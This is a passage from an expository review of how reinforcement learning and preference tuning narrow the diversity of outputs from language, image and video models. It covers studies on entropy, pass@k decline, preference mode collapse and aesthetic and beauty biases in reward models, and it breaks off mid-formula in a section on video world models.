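Rewarding a token can lower or raise entropy, depending on how likely the token already was. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives this for small updates. If training raises only one token's score, entropy falls when that token's probability is above 1 divided by the effective number of options, and rises when it is below. With four effective options, the threshold is 0.25, so rewarding a token with a probability of 0.5 lowers entropy, while rewarding one with a probability of 0.05 raises it. In a full GRPO step, the threshold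 depends on an average over all the tokens. If every token gets the same reward, the effects cancel out on average over the model's own samples, so entropy falls when the rewards go mostly to tokens that were already likely.

These changes happen mainly where the model has several plausible next tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a base model with its reinforcement-learned version on mathematical text and found that the more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8 per cent of the change in probabilities, and the most uncertain 5 per cent for half. The pattern may differ for conversation or stories. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that rewards for correct answers reduce entropy most at the tokens where solutions diverge. A strong enough KL penalty could prevent this, but at the moderate strengths developers usually choose, it mostly slows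 the fall in entropy.

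## Whether good answers or only bad ones disappear

Most diversity measures count mistakes as variety, so much of the diversity that training removes could be error or incoherence. In Olmo 3, the share of the lost diversity that came from errors varied widely between tasks.

Suppose a varied model gives ten different outputs in ten draws, and three of them are usable. A narrow model gives five different outputs, each twice, and all five are usable. The varied model has twice the effective number of outputs, but its user gets only three usable options and has to pick them out from seven bad ones, while the narrow model's user gets five. A model can also narrow too much. If the narrow model gave only two different outputs, its user would have fewer usable options than the varied model's user, even though every output was usable.

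### Programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured "effective semantic diversity", which is meant to count only outputs that are good enough and differ in content. They took 108 programming-competition problems and removed the goal from each. The remaining prompt describes an input, such as a list of entries with four numbers each, and asks for a function that processes it in any way. A program is valid if it runs without errors on every test input and always returns a value. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same values on all the test inputs, even if their code differs. Both checks only require running the code, so the test needs no AI judge.

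The researchers tested 19 models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with three styles of prompt. The table shows effect sizes, which are changes in a score divided by its standard deviation. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 or below -0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Share of valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Semantic diversity among valid programs only | Variety of code structure |
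|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +1.37 | +1.36 | not given | −0.34 |
| SFT to DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −0.71 | −0.90 |
| SFT to final model | +3.19 | +2.49 | −3.12 | −2.43 |

Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models vary less in form than SFT models but produce more useful variety. The valid programs don't become more varied. In a workshop version of the paper, they explain that the tuned models produce more good outputs overall, which outweighs the extra duplicates among them.

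However, their category of preference tuning is broader than usual. The final models compared here, from the Tulu 3 series, went through DPO and then RL with verifiable rewards. Only the comparison of SFT with DPO isolates preference tuning. In that comparison, the small gain in effective diversity could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but the loss of variety in code structure is clear.

The quality threshold is also low. A function that always returns 7 is valid, and one that always returns 8 counts as a second good output. Another weakness is that the published formula for comparing programs counts a working program and a broken one as a useful difference. Ten draws with five broken programs and five copies of one working program score 0.56. Ten draws with seven broken programs and three different working ones score only 0.53, although they offer three usable programs instead of one.

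The formula averages over pairs of outputs, so it describes what a user gets from two draws. Someone who draws hundreds may care more about the total number of different valid programs, and the ranking can reverse on that measure. Suppose a tuned model always gives a valid program, spread evenly over 5 kinds, while an untuned one gives a valid program 30 per cent of the time, spread evenly over 20 kinds. In 10 draws, the tuned model produces about 4.5 kinds on average and the untuned one about 2.8. In 100 draws, the tuned model still produces only 5 and the untuned one about 15.6.

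### Stories scored for quality

In a second task, Shypula and colleagues had the models write stories for 100 creative prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, another AI model, rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories from 0 to 1. For each pair, the researchers multiplied the two quality scores and one minus the similarity together. The table shows the published scores, averaged over the three prompt styles and rescaled to 0–100.

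| Base model | Embedding diversity: base, SFT, DPO | Quality-weighted diversity: base, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78, 68, 61 | 4.8, 12.3, 13.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76, 53, 47 | 7.0, 16.6, 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72, 59, 32 | 9.3, 19.4, 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66, 55, 27 | 15.3, 19.4, 18.5 |

The paper reports that preference tuning raises effective diversity in creative writing as well as in code. These scores are clearly higher than the base models' scores, but nearly all of the increase came with SFT. DPO then roughly halved the embedding diversity of the Llama 3.1 stories and left their quality-weighted diversity roughly unchanged.

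The weighted score stayed flat because two large changes offset each other. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, DPO raised the average quality score from 0.57 to 0.88. Since the formula multiplies by quality twice, this alone would have raised the weighted score to about 2.4 times its previous value. The score didn't rise, so the stories must have become much more alike, with their average dissimilarity falling from roughly 0.59 to 0.25. If the formula counted quality only once, DPO would score well below SFT. The flat result therefore depends on how heavily the formula weights quality, and it can't establish that DPO preserved variety among good stories.

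### Several answers in one reply

Replies can also become more alike because each one contains more. Suppose five base-model replies each give one tip for managing time, while a tuned model lists all five tips in every reply. The tuned model's replies are nearly identical, but the user still gets all five tips. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the narrowing on open questions. The title uses two terms from earlier work: distributional pluralism, which is variety across replies, and Overton pluralism, which is a range of reasonable views within a single reply.

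The study compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version, so its results reflect all of post-training, not just preference tuning. It used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed matters and 50 open questions, mostly requests for information or advice. On the disputed questions, the chat model's replies shared about twice as many of their words with each other as the base model's did, and were about eleven times as long. On the open questions, they shared three times as many and were nearly four times as long.

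To find out what had gone missing, Lake and colleagues drew five base replies to each question and compared each with a chat reply. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat reply covered the base reply's information and, separately, how helpful the base reply was. Base replies with information the chat reply lacked tended to be unhelpful, while the information in helpful ones was mostly in the chat reply too. On the disputed questions, most base replies answered yes or no, while the chat model shifted strongly towards presenting both sides.

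This is reasonable evidence that the chat model kept most of the useful content that was common in the base model's replies, but it is much weaker evidence about rare content. A reply with a probability of 1 per cent has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in five draws, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely replies rarer still. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings may also have favoured replies that resembled a chat assistant's. The chat model benefits from its long replies, which are more likely to cover short ones, but they also make it look more uniform, because common diversity measures favour shorter outputs (*Diverse, not Short*, 2025).

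Some of the base model's errors also came from the way the researchers prompted it. When they added instructions and three worked examples to the prompt, the average helpfulness of its replies to the disputed questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model. The similarity of its replies rose only from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. Better prompting thus removed many bad answers while reducing variety only slightly. The base model's replies were still less helpful than the chat model's, however, and matching them might still require some further loss of variety.

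Lake and colleagues then tried to get chat-like replies from the base model by prompting it with the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of the target reply. On the open questions, the closest of five attempts resembled a chat reply almost as much as two chat replies resemble each other (0.33 against 0.34). They take this as evidence that post-training selects useful behaviour the base model already had. The summary gave away much of the content, though, so the test shows that the base model could write such a reply, but not that it would have produced that content without the summary.

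A model can combine several tips or arguments in one reply by listing them, but it can't merge five stories or five working programs into one that way.

### Success on one attempt and on many

If someone can check the answers, bad outputs only waste time, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds matters more than the quality of a typical attempt. Training can raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds while lowering the chance that at least one of many does.

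For example, a model might solve problem A in 40 per cent of attempts and problem B in 5 per cent before training, then solve A in 90 per cent and B in 0.1 per cent afterwards. The table shows the average chance of solving a problem at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 54.8% |

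The trained model succeeds twice as often on the first attempt because it became more reliable on A. More attempts at A add almost nothing, and it almost never solves B. The original model overtakes the trained model at the fourth attempt.

Researchers have found this pattern in RL with verifiable rewards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) used the decline over many attempts to argue that such training does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who summarize the argument this way in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute it. In the argument, the boundary of a model's ability is the set of problems it can solve given many attempts.

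Lucky guesses are a problem for this argument. Yue and colleagues found the decline on AIME, an American mathematics competition, at 1,024 attempts per problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time.

### Diversity loss as overtraining

Chen and colleagues accept that success over many attempts falls, but they attribute this to how training is distributed across problems. In a typical setup, the model attempts each training problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can hardly improve the result over 256 attempts, and it still concentrates probability on the solutions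 the model was already most likely to produce. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 per cent, so most of the later training went to problems from which it had little left to learn. On two harder sets of test problems, average accuracy on one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth pass and the last, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

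Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. The total can therefore fall even if the model gains some new ability. Chance accounts for part of these changes. If a problem's true success rate hasn't changed and it is solved once in two batches of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. The researchers calculate that a problem with no successes in the earlier batch needs at least five in the later one before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the 5 per cent level.

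In another test, the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Success within 256 attempts then rose above the base model's on harder problems. Because all eight attempts are wrong, this training only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. The gain might come from new skill, or the model might just be spreading its attempts more widely and reaching solutions it could already have found. The selection also includes problems the model can already solve occasionally. A problem with a 5 per cent success rate yields no successes in eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, yet it is almost certain to be solved within 256.

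The proposed method, Bayesian boundary gating, gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves in at least half of its attempts. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that trains on every problem.

| Test | Base, 1 attempt | Gating, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | REINFORCE, 256 attempts | Gating, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
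| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The model thus kept the base model's success rate over many attempts and improved substantially with a single attempt. The method also reduces the reward for correct attempts, which explains some of this result, since that change alone recovered part of the loss. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is three problems. Every figure comes from a single training run of one 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO did better than gating with a single attempt, scoring 77.5 per cent on MATH-500.

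In runs that used only the reduced reward, stopping after five passes instead of 20 also raised MinervaMath success within 256 attempts from 77.9 to 79.4 per cent, but it lowered success on one attempt from 38.9 to 36.0 per cent. These results weaken the claim that RL with verifiable rewards can't teach a model anything new. But someone who plans to draw hundreds of attempts from a model trained in the ordinary way still faces the same loss, whatever its cause.

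### What carries over to preference tuning

RL with verifiable rewards is not preference tuning, and Chen and colleagues also used no KL penalty, which RLHF normally includes.

RLHF shares part of the mechanism, since it also learns from the model's own samples and so favours good replies that are already common. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the parallel is weaker.

The argument about solved problems applies less well to preference tuning, because a reward model has no point at which a prompt counts as solved. It will usually score one good reply above another, so training can keep shifting probability between replies even after all of them are acceptable. Preference tuning could therefore remove good answers that training with a correctness reward would keep, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

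### How many acceptable answers a task has

For a task with one right answer, such as a sum or a date, variation in the final answer is error, and a user who asks once benefits when it disappears. Variation in method is useful when the model often fails and someone can check its attempts or take a vote among them. A developer who runs hundreds of checked attempts at a hard problem may therefore prefer a less reliable model that has more ways of solving it. Without a check or a vote, a rare correct attempt doesn't help, because nobody can tell which one it is.

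Many tasks have several acceptable answers, such as writing test programs, finding proofs or suggesting ways to save money. For these tasks, tuning should be judged by how many different acceptable answers a user can get from as many responses as they are willing to sample. Tuning increases this number if the base model mostly fails, and reduces it if the base model already produces many kinds of good answers. If the answers fit in a list, a single long reply may be enough.

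A story prompt or a contested question has no right answer, so no test can show whether the answers that disappeared were errors or valid alternatives. Researchers have to use a quality score, which reflects somebody's taste. If the judge is an AI model trained on the same kind of preferences as the model it is scoring, it may rate unconventional work as poor. A measure that discards work rated poor would then show little loss, even if some readers would have liked the missing stories best.

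## Image models tuned on human preferences

Pictures, like stories, usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers try to improve image models by training them on what people like. Heavy preference tuning can make a model give all its pictures the same look, even when the prompts ask for quite different ones.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that software has added to real images. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and runs the model a few dozen times, removing some of the noise at each step while the prompt guides the result. A flow model is similar but learns a velocity, the direction and rate at which a noisy image should change to become a clean one.

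With the usual way of sampling a flow model, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image, so all variety among images for one prompt comes from the noise. Tuning leaves that noise as random as before, but Zhang and Liu explain in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) that it can change the model so that many different noise samples lead to nearly the same image.

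HPS-v2.1 and PickScore are two common reward models that score an image against its prompt. Both are fine-tuned from CLIP, a model that was trained to match images with captions, without any preference data. The fine-tuning trained them to predict which of several generated images people would choose.

Developers use these preferences in several ways. Reward-gradient methods, such as ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, calculate how small changes to an image would change its score and use the result to adjust the generator. Policy-gradient methods, such as DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, need only the score. They generate a group of images for each prompt and make the steps that led to the above-average ones more likely. A flow model's steps are normally deterministic, so Flow-GRPO adds random noise at each step during training to create probabilities it can adjust. Diffusion-DPO applies DPO to pairs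 of preferred and rejected images.

Changing the tuning method does not by itself prevent narrowing. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score. Two of the methods they tested, ReFL and DRaFT, reached high scores, but diversity fell sharply and the images matched their prompts less well. A third, DDPO, lost diversity quickly without reaching comparable scores.

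### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for a model that settles on a narrow range of images its reward model rates highly. The paper introduces DivGenBench to measure this, using 3,200 prompts split equally among faces, artistic style, layout and tone. Each prompt specifies the desired attribute, such as a painting in the Rococo style or an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model still varies its pictures when users ask for different things.

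Each group of prompts has its own measure:

- Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces, so lower scores mean more variety.
- Style coverage matches each generated image to the most similar painting in a large collection and estimates how many different paintings would turn up with unlimited images. It divides this by the same estimate for real paintings, so a score of 1 would match the range of real art.
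- Layout variety is one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

The researchers tuned FLUX.1 Dev, a flow model from Black Forest Labs, on HPS-v2.1 using several methods. Guo, Qian and colleagues suggest in *Position* (2026) that the original model had probably already received some aesthetic tuning, so the results show the effect of further preference tuning. The table also includes GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

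| Model | Preference score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

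Flow-GRPO produced the highest preference score and the largest losses. Style coverage fell by three-quarters and tonal variety by almost 60 per cent, and the model became worse at drawing what the prompt described. In Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiments, RLHF mainly made replies to the same prompt more alike and had little effect on variety across prompts. Here, the measures of faces, style and tone compare images from different prompts, and all three worsened.

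Twenty evaluators also preferred the original FLUX to Flow-GRPO when choosing which of five models best delivered the tonal variety the prompts asked for. They picked FLUX 26.7 per cent of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent.

SRPO, another tuning method, increased style coverage and made faces and layouts more varied, although tonal variety fell. So preference tuning does not reduce every kind of diversity. However, SRPO's preference score ended up below the original model's. SRPO trained for only 20 steps, the length its developers recommend, while Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO trained for 300. Steps in different methods aren't equivalent, but SRPO may have kept its variety partly because it optimized the score less.

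The choice of reward also affects style coverage. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded images for fitting their prompts, as measured by CLIP, Flow-GRPO kept a style coverage of 0.133 instead of 0.044. Its GenEval accuracy was 0.636, and its preference score still rose, to 0.343.

### The same algorithm with a checkable reward

Zhang and Liu studied a version of the flow model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained using Flow-GRPO, with GenEval as the reward. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning, so it helps separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of human preferences.

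By a strict standard, 91 per cent of the tuned model's images were correct, compared with 51 per cent of the original model's. The largest gain was on prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The original model got 16 per cent of these images right and solved only 69 per cent of the prompts in 32 attempts, while the tuned model got 94 per cent right and solved every prompt. Choosing the best of 128 images from the original model still did not match taking one image from the tuned model. For this skill at least, this is evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. On four other skills, the original model could already solve almost every prompt within 32 attempts, and training mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

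Images for the same prompt still became more alike. Average diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and from 0.34 to 0.24 when Zhang and Liu counted only correct images, so removing errors explains little of the loss. Flow-GRPO can evidently narrow a model even when the reward isn't based on aesthetic preferences. The drop in FLUX's accuracy, by contrast, seems to come from the preference reward, since the same algorithm raised accuracy when accuracy was the reward.

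### Correcting the reward model

Chen and colleagues attribute preference mode collapse to biases in the reward model. They note that HPS-v2.1, one such model, scores smooth, glossy images too highly. Adding "realistic" to the prompt for such an image lowers its score, bringing it closer to human judgment. Their method, D2-Align, replaces hand-picked words with a learned adjustment.

HPS-v2.1 turns the prompt and the image into lists of numbers and scores how closely they point in the same direction. D2-Align first keeps the image generator fixed and learns a vector b, which it adds to and subtracts from the prompt's list e. It then moves from the subtracted version past the added one:

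ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋)

If we ignore a rescaling step, e₊ is e + b and e₋ is e − b, so the new list is roughly e + 2b. D2-Align learns b for 3,000 steps, then freezes it and tunes the generator for 20 steps, scoring images against the adjusted prompt.

The tuned model scored higher than the original FLUX on the preference score and on all four kinds of variety, but slightly lower on GenEval accuracy. In a blind comparison on 100 other prompts, 20 evaluators picked the best of five images and chose D2-Align's 48 per cent of the time.

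The reason the correction works is less clear. The vector b is trained to raise the scores of images from the unmodified generator, and the training objective has no term for gloss or diversity. The unmodified generator's images may already score well against the adjusted prompt, so changing them during tuning would raise the score less.

A second test fits this explanation. The researchers used the corrected reward in DanceGRPO and left its other settings unchanged. Style coverage was 0.205 instead of 0.130, and GenEval accuracy was 0.641 instead of 0.522. But the preference score rose to only 0.319, a gain over the original model less than a fifth as large as ordinary DanceGRPO's. The score from a separate reward model, ImageReward, was 1.677, hardly higher than the original's 1.670. In this test, the correction prevented much of the damage largely because it kept the model from being tuned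 very far. D2-Align itself did better, with an ImageReward score of 1.771.

### Reward against diversity

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, attribute the narrowing to the training objective as well as to flawed rewards. Their starting point is the same optimum under a KL penalty that applies to language models. Their method, DRIFT, leaves the reward model alone and changes the training in three ways:

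- It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which leaves out extreme scores that would sharpen the model too quickly.
- It adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, mostly in the early steps, when the overall composition takes shape.
- It gives images a bonus, up to a limit, for differing from the others in their group.

The table shows results for two versions of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore, with rewards rescaled from 0 to 1. "Distance" is the average difference between images, measured by DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

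| Training | SD 1.5: reward | SD 1.5: distance | SD 1.5: Vendi | SD 3.5: reward | SD 3.5: distance | SD 3.5: Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the effective number of different images by about half, and adding a KL penalty restored only a little of the lost diversity. DRIFT did better than both methods on reward and diversity, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. But its Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was still about 40 per cent lower than the original model's in both cases.

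The distance column also favors DRIFT, because DRIFT's training bonus uses DreamSim. On the Vendi score, which was not used in training, DRIFT's lead over GRPO with a KL penalty was only about one effective image for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the reward was HPSv2 instead, another method, DiverseGRPO, had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT on that model (48.7 against 45.9) but a much lower reward.

### What reward models favour

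A high reward is useful only if it reflects what the user wanted. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), reward models typically favour particular styles, compositions and colour schemes, and repeated optimization shifts a generator's output towards them.

Guo and colleagues tested whether this taste can outweigh an explicit request. They took 300 ordinary image captions and used a language model to rewrite them to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. They generated one image from each version, then used reward models to pick which of the two images better fitted the rewritten caption. A larger AI model, whose ratings agreed strongly with human ones, supplied the correct answers.

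The table compares reward models with CLIP and BLIP, two image–text models that had no preference training. The unconventional image was the right choice in most pairs, so a model can gain accuracy simply by tending to choose unconventional images. The ranking score corrects for this, and on it 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Preference training | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
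| BLIP | No | 97% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | No | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% | 0.71 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% | 0.71 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% | 0.39 |

HPSv3, the newest model in the HPS series, did worse than chance. Several of these reward models were built from CLIP or BLIP, which handled the prompts well, so difficulty understanding the prompts is unlikely to explain the poor results.

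The same thing happened with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as they could. For prompts specifying anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP.

HPSv3 also gave low scores to real art. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15. The way its developers chose the training data may contribute. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time to take part, and the developers kept only image pairs with more than 95 per cent confidence in the annotators' agreement. Unusual tastes are most likely to appear in the pairs they discarded.

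### From the reward model to the generator

A biased reward model changes a generator only if someone uses it for training or guidance. Guo and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both tuned with Flow-GRPO, one on GenEval and the other on PickScore. They measured how far the HPSv3 score fell when they prompted for an unconventional image instead of an ordinary one. A large fall suggests that the model followed the prompt.

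The score fell by 5.2 points for the original model, 4.9 for the GenEval version and 2.8 for the PickScore version. Since the two tuned versions shared a starting model and an algorithm, the reward is the most likely reason for the difference between them. The PickScore version seems to have followed the prompts less strongly, but it did not ignore them. The number of times the unconventional image fitted its prompt better was not significantly lower than for the original model.

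DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 Dev tuned with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, was much worse. In about 64 per cent of cases, its image for the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than its image for the ordinary one did. It could draw happy faces but often failed at other emotions. On BLIP's measure of whether a face shows the requested expression, it scored 0.61 for happiness and 0.27 for anger, while the original FLUX scored about 0.5 for both.

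### Attractive faces

Some of this bias starts with the people who supply the judgments. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

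The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs and scored the results with five reward models. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of them, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. CLIP showed no such pattern. Among the reward models, ImageReward was the exception, at 0.30. Its annotators had rated images for fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, so the wording of the question may affect how much of this bias a reward model learns.

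To test whether the bias reaches the generated images, Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. As training went on, a classifier rated the faces from both models as more attractive. The faces also became noticeably younger and more female.

Another test used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and searches for starting noise that gives a higher reward. PixArt-α at first followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", producing images with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimizing for the reward model HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the images matched the prompt less well, so in this case attractiveness clearly counted more toward the reward than following the prompt did.

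### Taste in the training data

Aesthetic preferences can also shape a generator before any preference tuning, through the choice of training images. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, created the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores images for visual appeal. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images from a larger collection, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection.

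In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) looked at which images the predictor scored at 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality. Captions that mentioned women were more common among these images than chance would predict, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached the threshold, and none came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. The predictor gives flat pictures higher scores than photographs of objects, which may explain part of that gap. But it also gave higher scores to realistic paintings. The threshold was reached by 208 of 214 cityscapes by Edouard Cortès, but by only one of 762 works by Picasso.

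LAION trained the predictor on human ratings, mostly from English-speaking photographers on a competition website and from AI enthusiasts. In one of the three training sets, 50 people supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. Voters on the photography site often disagreed most about unconventional work. The data recorded how widely they disagreed about each picture, but LAION used only the average rating.

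This audit complicates a claim by Guo and colleagues, who trace demographic bias to the original training data and aesthetic bias to RLHF, because filtering the data by visual appeal introduces an aesthetic preference well before RLHF. The same predictor can act at both stages, since Kang and colleagues used its score as their reward. Taylor and colleagues did not train generators with and without the filter, so their audit shows which images it selects but not how much this changes the images a model generates.

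### Faces from finished generators

A finished image generator's bias reflects all these influences combined. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, collected 51,300 faces from 27 image generators, using prompts that never mentioned looks. When 550 American adults rated a smaller sample, they scored faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images as more attractive, on average, than photographs of real people. The photographs averaged 3.1 on a seven-point scale, and the generators averaged between 0.3 and 2.1 points higher.

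The advantage varied by group. On automated measures, faces generated from prompts for white people scored highest on average, and those from prompts for Nigerians scored lowest. The gap between white and Black faces was also larger among generated images than among photographs, so a constant bias in the measures can't fully explain it.

These results can't show how much of the effect comes from preference tuning because, as Alvero and colleagues point out, successive models also differ in their training data, filtering and architecture. Experiments by Mannering and colleagues provide better evidence, because the researchers tuned known models on known rewards.

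### Conventional beauty as a default

There is a reasonable case for making conventionally attractive images by default. If someone asks for a dog on a beach without specifying a style, the model has to choose one, and a style that most people like will satisfy more users than a random one. Tuning also removes some flaws, such as unwanted blur. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences when the user has not expressed any.

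DanceFlux often failed when asked for something other than its default, and on DivGenBench the most heavily tuned versions of FLUX produced similar images for prompts that named different styles. These models were harder to steer as well as less varied by default. A default is harder to defend when people who dislike it can't reliably get something else. A user who wants a frightened face for a film poster or a deliberately ugly picture for a satire gets little benefit from an image that most people would prefer.

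Guo and colleagues also argue, without testing it, that replacing a requested image with a prettier one signals to users that their taste is wrong and pushes them to conform.

The comparison of models suggests that developers may be able to improve ordinary pictures without making models fail at unconventional requests, though they might accept some failures if such requests are rare. Google's Nano Banana makes polished images on request, but when the prompt asked for an unconventional image, its score on HPSv3, which predicts human preference, fell by 9.4 points. This was the largest fall of any model tested, and a sign that Nano Banana followed the prompt. Flux Krea, tuned to the taste of one design team instead of a general average, also followed such prompts better than FLUX.1 Dev did. Because Nano Banana is a closed model, its result doesn't show which training choices let it make both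 kinds of image.

A default can also affect people who never chose it. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 people assessed job applicants with photographs. Those who had also seen profiles with AI-generated faces advanced 72.5 per cent of a set of real candidates to an interview, while those who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4 per cent. The researchers had picked AI faces that were rated highly attractive, so ordinary AI-generated faces might have a smaller effect.

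## Video models tuned on rewards

Videos can vary in every way pictures can, and also in how much moves, how the camera moves and how events turn out. A set of videos can therefore lose variety in motion or outcome while the videos still look different from each other. For example, if a model makes twenty videos of a falling vase, with different vases in different rooms, and the vase breaks every time, the set will score as varied on a measure of appearance even though no vase lands intact.

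Researchers usually measure motion by "dynamic degree", the share of videos whose movement passes a threshold. Each video is measured separately, so a model that always shows the same person walking briskly has a high dynamic degree but no variety. But a dynamic degree near zero does indicate little variety in motion, because almost every video is still.

### One recording for each scene

Some developers use video models as simulators, called world models, that continue a scene from its first frame. For these models, the right amount of variety is well defined, because each outcome should appear as often as it does in reality.

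Li and Chen (2026), in *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training*, give the example of a red cloth falling near a yellow object. The first frame doesn't show whether the cloth will touch the object, and 60 per cent of real continuations end in contact. The training data contain only one recorded continuation of each frame, and the usual reward is higher when the generated video agrees with it. If the model shows contact with probability p, it agrees with the recording with probability

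0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

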